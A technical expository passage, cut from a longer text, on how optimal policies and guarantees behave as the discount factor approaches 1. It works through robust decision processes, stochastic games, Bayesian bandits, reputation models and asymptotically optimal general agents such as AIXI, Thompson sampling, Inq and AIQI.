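Blackwell's argument depends on values being ratios of polynomials, and they may not be if the agent does not know the transition probabilities. In a robust decision process, the agent knows only a set of possible probabilities and judges each policy by its value under the worst ones in that set.

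*Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) begins with a process in which the agent has no choices. The agent receives a reward of 0 per step until it moves to one of two permanent states, a bad one with a reward of −1 per step and a neutral one with a reward of 0. The adversary picks the probability α of leaving at each step, and can send the agent to the bad state with probability at most α(1 − α). When α is small, nearly all departures can lead to the bad state, but they happen late.

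At γ = 0.99 the adversary's best choice is α = 1/11, which gives the agent a value of −0.82. At γ = 0.9999 it is α = 1/101, which gives −0.98. As γ goes to 1, α tends to 0 and the value tends to −1. But at α = 0 the agent never leaves, and its average reward is 0. The adversary's best choices therefore converge to a useless one, as the postponing agent's plans did.

The paper then gives the agent two actions with slightly different sets of possible probabilities. The boundaries of these sets cross infinitely often as α approaches 0. As γ rises, the worst case moves along the boundaries, and the better action changes at each crossing. No policy is therefore best for every γ close to 1, so no Blackwell-optimal policy exists.

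These changes matter little, however, because the worst-case values of both actions converge to the same number, so the loss from always using one of them shrinks to zero. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that this holds more generally if the adversary picks the probabilities separately for each state and action from a closed set. The best worst-case value then has a limit as γ approaches 1, even when the best policy keeps changing. Some policy that always takes the same action in the same state comes within any chosen tolerance of that best value for all γ close enough to 1, and it also has the best worst-case average reward.

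Blackwell-optimal policies exist again if the set of possible transition probabilities can be described with polynomials and exponentials. This condition covers nearly all the sets that people use in practice, but excludes sets whose boundaries oscillate like sin(1/x) near 0. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, had earlier announced that Blackwell-optimal policies exist for processes whose transition probabilities are mixtures of a few uncertain factors. That class includes processes like the counterexample, so the result needs an extra condition, such as that the set of possible probabilities has finitely many corners.

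Simple sets do not guarantee a Blackwell-optimal policy if one unknown affects several actions. In another example from Grand-Clément and colleagues, the agent makes one decision and the adversary picks a probability p. The first action gives a reward of 1 at every step with probability p, and otherwise nothing. The second gives a reward of 1 once with probability p, and otherwise nothing at first and 1 at every later step. The agent does best to randomize, taking the first action with probability 1 − 1/(2γ), which is 0.444 at γ = 0.9 and 0.495 at γ = 0.99. The best policy changes with γ, so again no policy is Blackwell-optimal.

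### Two patient opponents

A robust decision process resembles a zero-sum stochastic game, in which two players with opposite interests determine the payoffs and the next state. Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that the value of such a game converges as γ goes to 1 if there are finitely many states and actions and both players see the state and past actions. The average value over n stages converges to the same limit as n grows. Their proof describes optimal play by polynomial inequalities, so for γ near 1 the value is a power series in some root of 1 − γ and cannot keep oscillating as γ approaches 1. In one of Renault's examples the value is 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)), which is 0.909 at γ = 0.99 and 0.990 at γ = 0.9999.

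A player who doesn't know γ can't work out how to play just from the fact that the value converges. In a game called the Big Match, player 1 decides at each stage whether to stop, while player 2 secretly chooses left or right. If player 1 continues, player 1 receives 1 for that stage if player 2 chose right and 0 if player 2 chose left. If player 1 stops, the payoff is fixed forever, at 1 if player 2 chose left and 0 if player 2 chose right. The value is 1/2 for every γ and every number of stages.

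For a given γ, player 1 can secure 1/2 by stopping with a constant probability of about 1 − γ at each stage. But if the score is the long-run average, no constant probability secures more than 0. Player 2 can hold the average to 0 by always choosing left if player 1 never stops, and by always choosing right until player 1 stops if the probability is positive. So a constant probability that is optimal at γ = 0.9999 guarantees only 0 under the long-run average, although the value at every γ is 1/2.

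David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson solved this problem in 1968 with a strategy that uses memory. Player 1 stops with probability 1/(d + M + 1)², where d is the number of times player 2 has chosen right minus the number of times player 2 has chosen left, and M is a fixed positive integer. Frequent choices of left make player 1 more likely to stop, which is when stopping benefits player 1. With M large enough, this one strategy secures a payoff as close to 1/2 as desired in every sufficiently long game. Renault uses the term uniform value for an amount that both players can secure in this sense, without knowing exactly how long the game is. Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that every finite stochastic game with observed states and actions has a uniform value.

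With infinitely many actions, even the value can fail to converge. Vigeral (2013), in *A Zero-Sum Stochastic Game with Compact Action Sets and no Asymptotic Value*, starts from a finite game with two temporary states, which pay 1 and −1. In each, both players choose whether to stay or quit. If exactly one quits, the game moves to the other temporary state. If both quit, the current payoff may become permanent, with probability p₊ in the good state and p₋ in the bad one. As γ goes to 1 the value tends to

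(√p₊ − √p₋)/(√p₊ + √p₋),

which is 1/3 if p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 1/4. More patient players quit less often. Vigeral replaces the two choices with a continuous range and lets the ratio of p₊ to p₋ vary slowly back and forth as the players' choices approach 0. All payoffs and transition probabilities are continuous, but growing patience carries the players through endless oscillations, and the value oscillates with them. In one game of this type, player 1 can secure a payoff of 1 if the number of stages is an even power of ten, and player 2 can hold player 1 to −1 if it is an odd power.

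Hidden information can also prevent convergence, even without a continuous range of actions. *Zero-sum repeated games* (Ziliotto, 2013) constructs a game in which both players see each other's actions but learn about the state only through public signals. They must therefore act on their beliefs, which can take infinitely many values even if the state cannot. The discounted value does not converge as γ goes to 1. This disproved a long-standing conjecture that every zero-sum repeated game has a limiting value, and a second conjecture that a better-informed player can always secure that value in long games.

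## More patience or more data: Bayesian learners and reputations

An agent that has to learn about its environment must decide how much reward to give up for information. A more patient agent is willing to give up more. But at any fixed level of patience, the agent may stop testing an option, and after that it gets no more data about that option, however long it runs.

The simplest model of this choice is a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. At every step the agent pulls one of several arms, each of which pays out with fixed probabilities. Suppose there are two arms. One always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 with probability 0.7 if it is good and 0.3 if it is bad, and otherwise pays 0. The agent initially considers the second arm equally likely to be good or bad.

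### When to give up on an arm

The agent learns nothing from pulling the known arm. If it prefers that arm today, it will have the same beliefs tomorrow and make the same choice, so it never returns to the unknown arm. *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits* (Berry and Fristedt, 1979) proves that this holds for a broad class of discount rules, including a fixed γ and a finite lifetime. The agent therefore only has to decide when to stop pulling the unknown arm.

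Each success multiplies the odds that the arm is good by 7/3, and each failure multiplies them by 3/7. When failures exceed successes by k, the odds are (3/7)ᵏ, whatever the order of the results. The best policy is to stop once failures exceed successes by some number N.

To find N, compare stopping at a surplus of k with carrying on until the surplus is k + 1. Let T be the number of pulls this takes, and let φ be the expected value of γᵀ, counting γᵀ as 0 if the surplus never gets there. If the arm pays with probability p, the next pull either fails, which is enough, or succeeds, and then the surplus has to rise twice. So

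φ = γ[(1 − p) + pφ²], which gives φ = (1 − √(1 − 4p(1 − p)γ²))/(2pγ).

Write φ₊ for the value of φ when the arm is good and φ₋ for its value when the arm is bad. Compared with the known arm, each pull gains 0.2 on average if the arm is good and loses 0.2 if it is bad. With the usual factor 1 − γ, carrying on therefore gains 0.2(1 − φ₊) in the good case and loses 0.2(1 − φ₋) in the bad case. It is worthwhile if

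(3/7)ᵏ × (1 − φ₊) > 1 − φ₋.

The left side shrinks as k grows, so N is the smallest k for which the inequality fails. At γ = 0.9, φ₊ is 0.345 and φ₋ is 0.805, so the inequality holds when (3/7)ᵏ is above 0.298. It is 0.429 for k = 1 and 0.184 for k = 2, so N = 2. After a single failure the arm's expected reward is only 0.42, but the agent tries again because it can keep choosing the arm if the results improve.

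At γ = 1, φ is the probability that the surplus ever rises by one, which is 3/7 for a good arm and 1 for a bad arm. A good arm is dropped only if its surplus rises by N, which happens with probability (3/7)ᴺ.

| γ | N | Chance of dropping a good arm | Normalised regret, good arm | Normalised regret, bad arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 18% | 0.024 | 0.070 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 3.4% | 0.0061 | 0.019 |
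| 0.999 | 7 | 0.3% | 0.0005 | 0.0035 |
| 0.9999 | 10 | 0.02% | 0.00004 | 0.0005 |

Normalised regret is regret in discounted value multiplied by 1 − γ. The agent always drops a bad arm eventually, after 2.5N pulls on average, so its regret in that case is the reward it loses while trying the arm. Without the factor 1 − γ, the expected regret averaged over the two cases rises from 0.47 at γ = 0.9 to 2.70 at γ = 0.9999. The time scale 1/(1 − γ) grows a thousandfold over the same range, so normalised regret falls.

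The same calculation extends to several unknown arms. The Gittins index of an arm is the constant payment that would leave the agent indifferent between taking it forever and pulling the arm at least once more, with the option of switching to the payment later. *The Gittins Index* (2025) states the main theorem that, for independent arms, a policy is optimal if and only if it always picks an arm with the highest index. At γ = 0.9 the unknown arm has an index of 0.608 before the first pull, 0.536 after one failure and 0.453 after two, which is below the 0.5 that the known arm pays. At γ = 0.99 the index starts at 0.684. An arm's index changes only when the agent pulls it, so a good arm with an unlucky start can stay below the others forever.

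The theorem needs a fixed γ and an infinite horizon. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) shows that with a finite horizon the index policy can choose a different arm from the Bayes-optimal policy, although in simulations with two arms and short horizons the two policies were almost indistinguishable.

### Wrong forever, but rarely

At every γ below 1, the agent may drop a good arm and never discover its mistake. If the arm is good, the expected shortfall in the agent's future value tends to 0.2 × (3/7)ᴺ as the agent ages. This limit is 0.037 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0005 at γ = 0.999. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal at any fixed γ.

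But the shortfall that remains goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. Taking the limits in the other order gives the same result. At any fixed age, if γ is close enough to 1, N is so large that the agent is still testing the arm and will almost certainly keep it if it is good. If the arm is bad, the rest of the trial takes up a vanishing share of the effective horizon. So the expected shortfall tends to 0 in either order. The same is true of Kim and Lee's agent, which never stops choosing some actions at random. The verdict therefore depends on the test, since the loss vanishes as patience grows but the agent does not eventually act optimally for any γ.

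The policies themselves converge to a bad one. As γ approaches 1, N goes to infinity, so the limiting policy never drops the unknown arm and loses 0.2 per step forever if that arm is bad. Kelly, in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One*, studied several arms whose success rates are independent draws from the same distribution. Under a mild condition on that distribution, the optimal policy tends to the "rule of least failures", which always pulls the arm that has failed the fewest times. This rule is a good guide to a very patient agent's early choices, but it performs poorly if followed forever. If two arms succeed with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the agent eventually sees about the same number of failures on each, so the better arm gets only 70% of the pulls and the average reward is 0.58 instead of 0.7.

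In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild modelled a shop that tries out prices to learn about demand, and showed that a seller who experiments optimally is not certain to learn the truth. Whether this is a defect depends on the criterion. According to Jacko's *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), researchers who follow Herbert Robbins first require that the agent be certain to identify the better arm in infinite time, and only then consider how much reward it gives up in doing so. Followers of Donald Berry and John Gittins instead let the agent trade learning against earning, at a rate that the horizon or the discount factor determines.

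### Learning a whole class as γ goes to 1

Vanessa Kosoy and other researchers who study learning in general environments use a criterion that the bandit agent passes. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a post that explains part of Kosoy's work, defines a hypothesis class as learnable if there is a family of policies π(γ), one for each discount factor, such that for every environment ν in the class

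Reg(π(γ), ν, γ) → 0 as γ → 1,

where Reg is normalised regret. The agent may use a different policy for each γ, and no single policy in the family has to find the best action eventually.

Every class of bandits is learnable. A sufficiently patient agent can mostly pull the arm with the best average so far and test the others less and less often. Some classes that contain traps are not learnable, because testing one hypothesis can do permanent damage if another is true.

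The post also gives a theorem about Bayes-optimal policies. If a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every environment in it a positive weight, the Bayes-optimal policies for each γ learn the class. The proof uses Bayesian regret, which is the average of the regrets weighted by the prior:

1. Take any family of policies that learns the class. For any tolerance, finitely many environments hold all but that much of the prior weight. The family's regret in each of them goes to 0, and the other environments can't add more than their total weight, because normalised regret is at most 1. So the family's Bayesian regret goes to 0.
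2. The Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest Bayesian regret of all policies, so its Bayesian regret goes to 0 as well.
3. The regret in environment ν is at most the Bayesian regret divided by w(ν). Since w(ν) is fixed and positive, this also goes to 0.

In the bandit example, the Bayesian regret at γ = 0.99 is 0.0124 and each case has weight 1/2, so the regret in either case is at most 0.0248.

The division by w(ν) makes the necessary patience depend on the prior. Suppose the agent gives the good case a probability of only 2%. At γ = 0.99 it never tries the unknown arm, so if the arm is good its regret is the full 0.2. At γ = 0.999 it drops the arm at a surplus of two failures, and at γ = 0.9999 at a surplus of five. For any fixed positive weight on the good case, the regret in that case goes to 0 as γ goes to 1, but for any fixed γ, the regret is 0.2 once the weight is small enough. The two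 iterated limits therefore differ here, at 0 and 0.2, although an agent with a tiny weight on the good case still expects to lose almost nothing under its own prior.

### Priors that stop exploration for good

The theorem does not cover AIXI, because its hypothesis class of all computable environments includes environments with traps and is not learnable. Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later showed how much AIXI's behaviour depends on the prior.

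AIXI's prior weights depend on program lengths, which in turn depend on the programming language. The choice of language hardly matters for pure prediction, since changing it adds at most a constant number of errors. But Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that can make an agent that chooses actions stick to almost any policy.

For any computable policy π and any of AIXI's usual mixtures ξ, we can define an environment, "hell", that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. A mixture that gives hell weight 1/(1 + ε) and ξ weight ε/(1 + ε) is still a legitimate AIXI prior, because hell is in AIXI's class of environments.

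With ε = 0.1, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of hell. Deviating from π earns nothing in hell and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. If the agent expects 0.5 from following π, it follows π. As long as it does so, hell and ξ give the same probabilities to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds at 10 to 1, even after a million steps. Only deviating could provide evidence to distinguish the two hypotheses, and the agent deviates only if the expected value of following π falls to ε or below.

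In the bandit problem, more patience makes an agent with an unfavourable prior try the unknown arm, because a trial risks only a few poor rewards. Under the dogmatic prior, a trial could lose the agent all its future rewards. Raising γ scales up that possible loss along with the possible gain, so deviating is still worth at most 0.09.

Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy and any tolerance, there is a prior of this kind with which AIXI earns, in every environment, within that tolerance of what the policy earns. AIXI still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn the results of those it avoids, so some researchers add an explicit drive to explore.

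Another of their priors makes AIXI indifferent between all policies if its lifetime is m steps. Every program starts with m extra bits, which the environment uses to scramble the agent's first m actions. All scramblings are equally likely, so no action looks better than any other. Because this prior depends on m, the proof gives an indifferent agent for every finite lifetime, but not a single prior that keeps the agent indifferent for all lifetimes.

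### Building a reputation

Game theorists have studied a related problem in which the patient player already knows the truth and others learn about that player. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) uses the example of a firm that sells to a new customer each period. The firm chooses high or low effort, and at the same time the customer chooses a customised or standard product. The first number in each cell is the firm's payoff.

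| | Customised | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort always earns the firm 1 more than high effort. A customer buys the customised product only if they think high effort is at least 50% likely. In a single round, the firm therefore chooses low effort, the customer buys the standard product, and the firm earns 1.

Now suppose customers give a small probability w to the firm being "committed", meaning it always makes high effort. Otherwise it is "normal" and maximises its discounted payoff. If customers can see all past efforts, a normal firm can imitate a committed one. Each time a customer thinks high effort is no more than 50% likely and the firm makes it, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability of commitment. If w is 0.01, six doublings raise it to 0.64, so at most six customers buy the standard product. The normal firm can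 therefore secure at least 2γ⁶, which is 1.88 at γ = 0.99 and 1.99 at γ = 0.999.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1992 that this works even if customers see only noisy signals of effort. Suppose each customer leaves a good review with probability 2/3 after high effort and 1/3 after low effort. If everyone knows that the firm is normal, the only equilibrium outcome is low effort forever, and the firm earns 1. If w is positive, however small, the normal firm's payoff in every equilibrium rises to at least 2 in the limit as γ goes to 1.

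Mailath and Samuelson present a short proof by Olivier Gossner that counts prediction errors. It measures each error by relative entropy, the expected logarithm of the true probability of a signal divided by the predicted one. If a normal firm imitates a committed one, customers' expected errors over all time add up to at most ln(1/w). A customer who buys the standard product expects a good review with probability at most 1/2, when the true probability is 2/3. That error is at least

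(2/3) ln(4/3) + (1/3) ln(2/3) ≈ 0.0566.

For w = 0.01, the expected number of such customers is therefore at most 4.605/0.0566, or about 81. This bound does not depend on γ, so a patient enough firm loses almost nothing by waiting for its reputation to form. At γ = 0.999 it earns at least 1.84.

### Losing the reputation

The reputation does not last if monitoring is noisy. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, fix both w and γ and follow play over time. They assume that every signal can occur after every action, that customers could identify any constant level of effort from enough signals, and that the committed behaviour is not an equilibrium of the single round. If the firm is normal, in every equilibrium customers become certain of this in the long run with probability 1.

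This happens because a reputation takes continued effort to maintain, and the firm makes that effort only if its customers are still learning. If customers were certain that a normal firm would make a high effort, they would learn nothing about its type from reviews. In the simplest equilibria, where behaviour depends only on the firm's current reputation, the firm would then gain nothing from the effort and would prefer to save the cost. So a normal firm must sometimes make a low effort, and customers gradually learn its type from its reviews. More generally, once customers' beliefs have nearly settled, one more bad review barely changes them, so the firm can cut its effort with little harm to its reputation. After many such cuts, customers eventually learn its type. If customers could see effort directly, a single lapse would expose the firm, and its fear of exposure could sustain the reputation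 forever.

Fudenberg and Levine's result concerns the payoff measured from the start as γ goes to 1, while Cripps and colleagues hold γ fixed and let time go to infinity. Both results can be true of the same equilibrium. In the example with noisy reviews, Mailath and Samuelson describe equilibria in which a patient normal firm expects a payoff above 1.75 at the start, although with probability close to 1 play eventually settles permanently into low effort and standard products. This happens so late that, after discounting, it barely affects the firm's payoff measured from the start.

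The order therefore matters for the firm's future payoff at age t. Suppose later customers can also see what earlier ones bought. If t goes to infinity first, the normal firm's play settles into the equilibrium with payoff 1, and raising γ afterwards leaves the limit at 1. If γ goes to 1 first, the limit is at least 2 at every fixed t, because after any finite number of reviews customers still assign some probability to the firm being committed. The two limits therefore differ by at least 1, whereas the bandit agent's expected shortfall was 0 in both orders.

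Mailath and Samuelson argue that the distant future is worth studying even though the firm discounts it, because an observer often doesn't know how old a relationship is, and a social planner may care about later customers as much as earlier ones. Cripps and colleagues suggest that models of lasting reputations should include something that keeps renewing customers' uncertainty, such as a firm whose type can change.

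### Patience against a vanishing prior

The reputation result also depends on whether γ goes to 1 before or after the prior probability of commitment, w, goes to 0. In the example with noisy reviews, Gossner's argument guarantees the firm a payoff of about 2 × [1 − (1 − γ) ln(1/w)/0.0566]. When this is below 1, the firm can still guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by always choosing low effort.

| | w = 10⁻² | w = 10⁻⁶ | w = 10⁻¹² | w = 10⁻²⁴ |
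|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| γ = 0.999 | 1.84 | 1.51 | 1.02 | 1 |
| γ = 0.9999 | 1.98 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 1.80 |

The guarantee approaches 2 as γ rises with w fixed, but falls back to 1 as w shrinks with γ fixed. A weak guarantee does not rule out high payoffs, but *Order of limits in reputations* (Dalkıran, 2016) shows that a small enough departure from complete information cannot create equilibrium payoffs far from those possible without it. This result holds at any fixed discount factor, however close to 1, in games between one long-lived player and a sequence of short-lived ones under noisy public monitoring. A tiny chance of commitment therefore transforms the game only if the player becomes patient enough for that chance. The bandit agent that gave the good case a 2% probability needed extra patience for the same reason.

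A small error in the customers' model can undo the result even when γ goes to 1 first. In *The fragility of reputation effects*, Vong (2026) supposes that customers overestimate how often a committed firm would get good reviews. For example, they might expect 67.7% when the true rate is 66.7%, but be right about a normal firm. No behaviour can produce that many good reviews, so even if a firm always makes high effort, its reviews fit a committed firm slightly less well than a normal firm making the same effort. With an error this size, the odds that the firm is committed, relative to that alternative, shrink by a factor of e about every 4,400 reviews. A firm with γ = 0.99 would hardly be affected, but for any fixed error, a patient enough firm spends nearly all its effective horizon without a reputation.

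Vong proves that if γ goes to 1 first and the error then goes to 0, the normal firm's highest equilibrium payoff is no more than it would get if everyone knew its type, which in this example is a payoff of 1. If the error goes to 0 first, with γ fixed, the model becomes the standard reputation model. The error does harm only if it makes the record customers expect from a committed firm impossible to match. If customers expect a committed firm to make a high effort only 60% of the time and overestimate its good reviews by the same small amount, a normal firm can match the expected record by making a high effort slightly more often, and it still benefits from its reputation.

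## Universal agents that are optimal eventually but not soon

A Bayes-optimal agent such as AIXI can stop exploring while it is still mistaken, as the bandit agent did when it dropped a good arm. Researchers have designed several agents that explore more than AIXI and proved that these agents eventually act optimally, or nearly so, in very large classes of environments. The proofs give no useful upper bound on how long this takes.

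### Three meanings of "eventually"

Let the shortfall at step t be the best attainable discounted value from that point on, minus the agent's own. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, distinguish several kinds of asymptotic optimality:

- strong: the shortfall goes to 0 with probability 1;
- in mean: the expected shortfall goes to 0;
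- weak: the average shortfall over the first t steps goes to 0 with probability 1.

Strong optimality implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. A bandit with one arm that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0 is enough to distinguish all three. With γ = 0.9, pulling the worse arm once lowers the value at the time of the pull by 0.1. Four agents mostly pull the better arm but keep trying the worse one.

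| When the agent pulls the worse arm | Strong | In mean | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| At step t with probability 1/t, decided afresh each time | yes | yes | yes |
| Twice in a row, starting at step t with probability 1/t | no | yes | yes |
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … | no | no | yes |
| At every step from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, with probability 1/n for each such block | no | yes | no |

The first agent never stops exploring, but its shortfall before each random choice is at most 1/t. The second agent is committed once it makes the first of two pulls, so its shortfall is then at least 0.1, and this happens infinitely often. The third makes only 11 bad pulls in its first 1,024 steps, but its shortfall at each of them is certain to be at least 0.1. The fourth has bad blocks less and less often, but it has infinitely many, and each is long enough to bring the average shortfall back up to about one half.

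### Why a fixed rule cannot explore enough

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in every computable environment, for any computable discount. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the next 29 steps carry just over a quarter of the total weight. In environment A, the action "up" always pays 0.5 and "down" always pays 0. A policy that played down 29 times in a row would have a value of at most 0.374 at the start of the run. A strongly optimal policy must avoid such runs from some step T onwards, because its value in A has to converge to the optimal 0.5.

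Environment B is the same as A until step T. After that, the 29th down in a row pays 1, and so does every later down. The policy never completes such a run, so it gets the same rewards in B as in A, and its value is at most 0.5. Playing down at every step would be worth at least 0.99²⁸, or about 0.755. The policy's value in B therefore stays at least 0.25 below optimal forever.

The proof can pick T because a deterministic policy has only one possible future in A. A random policy can avoid this problem. Suppose the agent plays down at step t with probability t^(−1/29), independently at each step. This probability goes to 0, so the agent's shortfall in A does too. But a run of 29 downs around step t has probability about 1/t, and these probabilities add up to infinity, so the agent will eventually complete such a run. However, it still plays down 62% of the time after a million steps, and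 this figure falls below 10% only after 10²⁹ steps. If the agent explored with probability 1/t instead, a run would have probability about t⁻²⁹, and the agent would probably never find the reward if T is large.

Whether weak optimality is possible depends on the discount. For a fixed γ, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent for all deterministic computable environments. The agent keeps a list of these environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits everything it has seen. At each step t, it also has a 1/t probability of starting a burst of ln t random actions. Exploration takes up fewer than 100 of the first million steps on average, so the agent loses little by it. The bursts eventually grow longer than any fixed horizon, as the proof requires. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 299 steps, and the bursts reach that length after about 10¹³⁰ steps.

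Under the quadratic discount, whose horizon at age t is about t steps, no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. Suppose the action "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0.25, but down might give 1 forever once the agent has played it from some step t to step 2t. An agent that makes such trials infinitely often spends a fixed fraction of its life on them, so its average shortfall doesn't vanish. An agent that stops making them may miss the reward of 1, although always playing down would have a value of 0.625, compared with 0.5 for always playing up.

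Lattimore and Hutter also show that no computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal in every computable environment. For any such policy, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses. The policy always receives 0, so its shortfall is always 1.

### Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq

A Thompson sampling agent explores by drawing one environment at random from its posterior, following the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then drawing again. Leike and colleagues prove that this agent is optimal in mean for any countable class of environments that contains the true one. Their proof requires no condition on how fast the horizon grows, so the result also covers the quadratic discount.

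The posterior weight of the true environment almost surely stays above some positive number, so the agent keeps drawing it. The agent also keeps drawing any false hypothesis that retains weight. Each time it draws a hypothesis, it follows that hypothesis's best policy, and the hypothesis loses weight if the results differ from its predictions. The hypotheses that retain weight therefore correctly predict the results of the policies the agent keeps trying, which include their own best policies and the true environment's best policy. So their best policies must be nearly optimal in the true environment too.

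The same commitment to a drawn hypothesis prevents strong optimality. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and the agent can also take a two-step detour that gives no reward. Under each false hypothesis, the detour leads to a better reward after some particular date. There are infinitely many such dates, so the agent must keep checking. After the first step of the detour, turning back is worth 0.45 at γ = 0.9 and continuing is worth at most 0.405, but the agent continues because it is following the hypothesis it drew. It makes this mistake infinitely often, like the second bandit agent. Leike and colleagues expect that drawing a new hypothesis at every step would help under strong assumptions about the discount. They leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal.

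Lattimore and Hutter's agent BayesExp has separate phases in which it ignores reward and seeks information. It is weakly optimal in random as well as deterministic environments if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Because it explores everything that might be informative, it also learns to predict the results of policies it doesn't follow. Thompson sampling may not, since it tries only policies that are optimal under some hypothesis.

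Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, achieved the strong form with an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m, each of which is the m-step plan that it expects to change its beliefs most. It measures this change, the information gain, by the relative entropy between its beliefs after the expedition and before it. At each step it takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

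min { 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain },

where η is a constant. An m-step expedition may have begun at any of m different steps, and the first term keeps the total probability from exceeding 1. If Inq doesn't explore, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

Inq's prior has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount of information to gain. If the expected gain from some expedition stayed above a fixed amount, Inq would complete it infinitely often and gain more information than that, which is impossible. The expected gain from every expedition therefore goes to 0, and so does the probability of exploring. By then Inq's beliefs about any plan of a given length are close to the truth, so the Bayes-optimal action is close to optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) notes that readers used to simpler exploration methods may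 be surprised by how much complexity general environments require. In ordinary Markov decision processes, occasional random actions are enough.

Inq decides at each step whether to continue an expedition, because an agent that committed to long expeditions in advance would repeat the mistake of Thompson sampling. But this makes long expeditions extremely rare. Inq takes each action of a ten-step expedition with probability at most 1/1,100, so the probability of choosing all ten in this way is at most about 4 × 10⁻³¹.

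The proof also needs a bounded horizon, meaning that for any small fraction, there is a fixed number of steps that holds all but that fraction of the weight on future rewards, whatever the agent's age. Inq's error about the next k steps goes to 0 as its age t grows if k is fixed, but it need not if k grows with t. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspected that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. The question still appears to be open, and Kim and Lee's more recent result also requires a bounded horizon.

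Cohen and colleagues compared the three agents in simulated grids where one cell dispensed rewards. In a 10 × 10 grid they performed about equally well. In a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling, probably because Thompson sampling often drew hypotheses that placed the reward beyond its six-step planning horizon and then moved at random. These differences over a short run don't follow from the theorems.

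### AIQI: a different agent for each tolerance

Kim and Lee's AIQI, which predicts its own returns without modelling its environment, works as follows:

1. It adds up the discounted rewards from each block of H steps and rounds the total down to a multiple of 1/M.
2. It learns to predict this rounded return from the history and the next action. A return is known only H steps later, so AIQI uses N predictors in rotation, with N at least H. Each predictor handles every Nth step, and the returns from its earlier turns are complete when its next turn comes.
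3. It calculates the expected return of each available action and takes the action with the highest one.
4. With probability τ, it instead picks an action at random.

Kim and Lee prove that, with probability 1, AIQI eventually stays within ε of optimal if its exploration rate τ is at most ε(1 − γ)/10 and it uses at least 10/(ε(1 − γ)) levels of return. At γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 gives τ = 0.001, 1,000 levels and H = 66, while ε = 0.01 gives τ = 0.0001, 10,000 levels and H = 88. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy can eventually stay within ε of optimal in every computable environment for any ε below 1/4.

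Inq is a single agent whose shortfall goes to 0, while AIQI is a family of agents, and getting a smaller shortfall requires choosing a different member at the start.

The order of limits matters within this family. Suppose two actions pay 1 and 0, AIQI initially underrates the better one, and a single trial would correct the mistake. The probability that it hasn't tried the better action after t steps is (1 − τ/2)ᵗ. With τ = 0.001, this is 95% after 100 steps and 0.7% after 10,000. If t goes to infinity first, the expected loss per step tends to τ/2, which then goes to 0 with τ. If τ goes to 0 first, the agent doesn't try the better action within any fixed number of steps, so it loses 1 at every step.

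Longer plans make the problem worse. With two actions, AIQI follows a given plan of l steps by chance with a probability of at least (τ/2)ˡ, so its predictions about such plans may improve very slowly. Kim and Lee's proof divides the prediction error on the agent's usual path by powers of τ/2. For any fixed τ, that error eventually becomes small enough. But at γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the proof involves plans of up to 39 steps and applies only once the error has fallen to about 10⁻¹²⁹. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. Kim and Lee's experiments on small games used far coarser settings, with at most 13 levels of return, a lasting exploration rate of 1% and 100,000 steps of learning.

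### A thousand arms

Leike and colleagues give an example in which the agent that is eventually optimal does much worse at first. Of n + 1 arms, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 − ε, one of the other n arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. The agent knows this but considers each of the other n arms equally likely to be the best.

If the agent tried the n arms in turn until it found the best one, its discounted value would be (1 − γⁿ)/(n(1 − γ)). With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this exceeds the 0.99 from arm 1 only if γ is above about 0.99998. At any lower γ, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls arm 1 forever and loses 0.01 per step.

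Thompson sampling never pulls arm 1, because it isn't the best arm under any hypothesis. If the agent draws a new hypothesis at every step, it tries the other arms in random order and makes (n − 1)/2 bad pulls on average. (The version in the theorem draws once per effective horizon and would lose more.)

| Steps | Expected loss, Bayes-optimal | Expected loss, Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 95 |
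| 1,000 | 10 | 500 |
| 49,950 | 500 | 500 |
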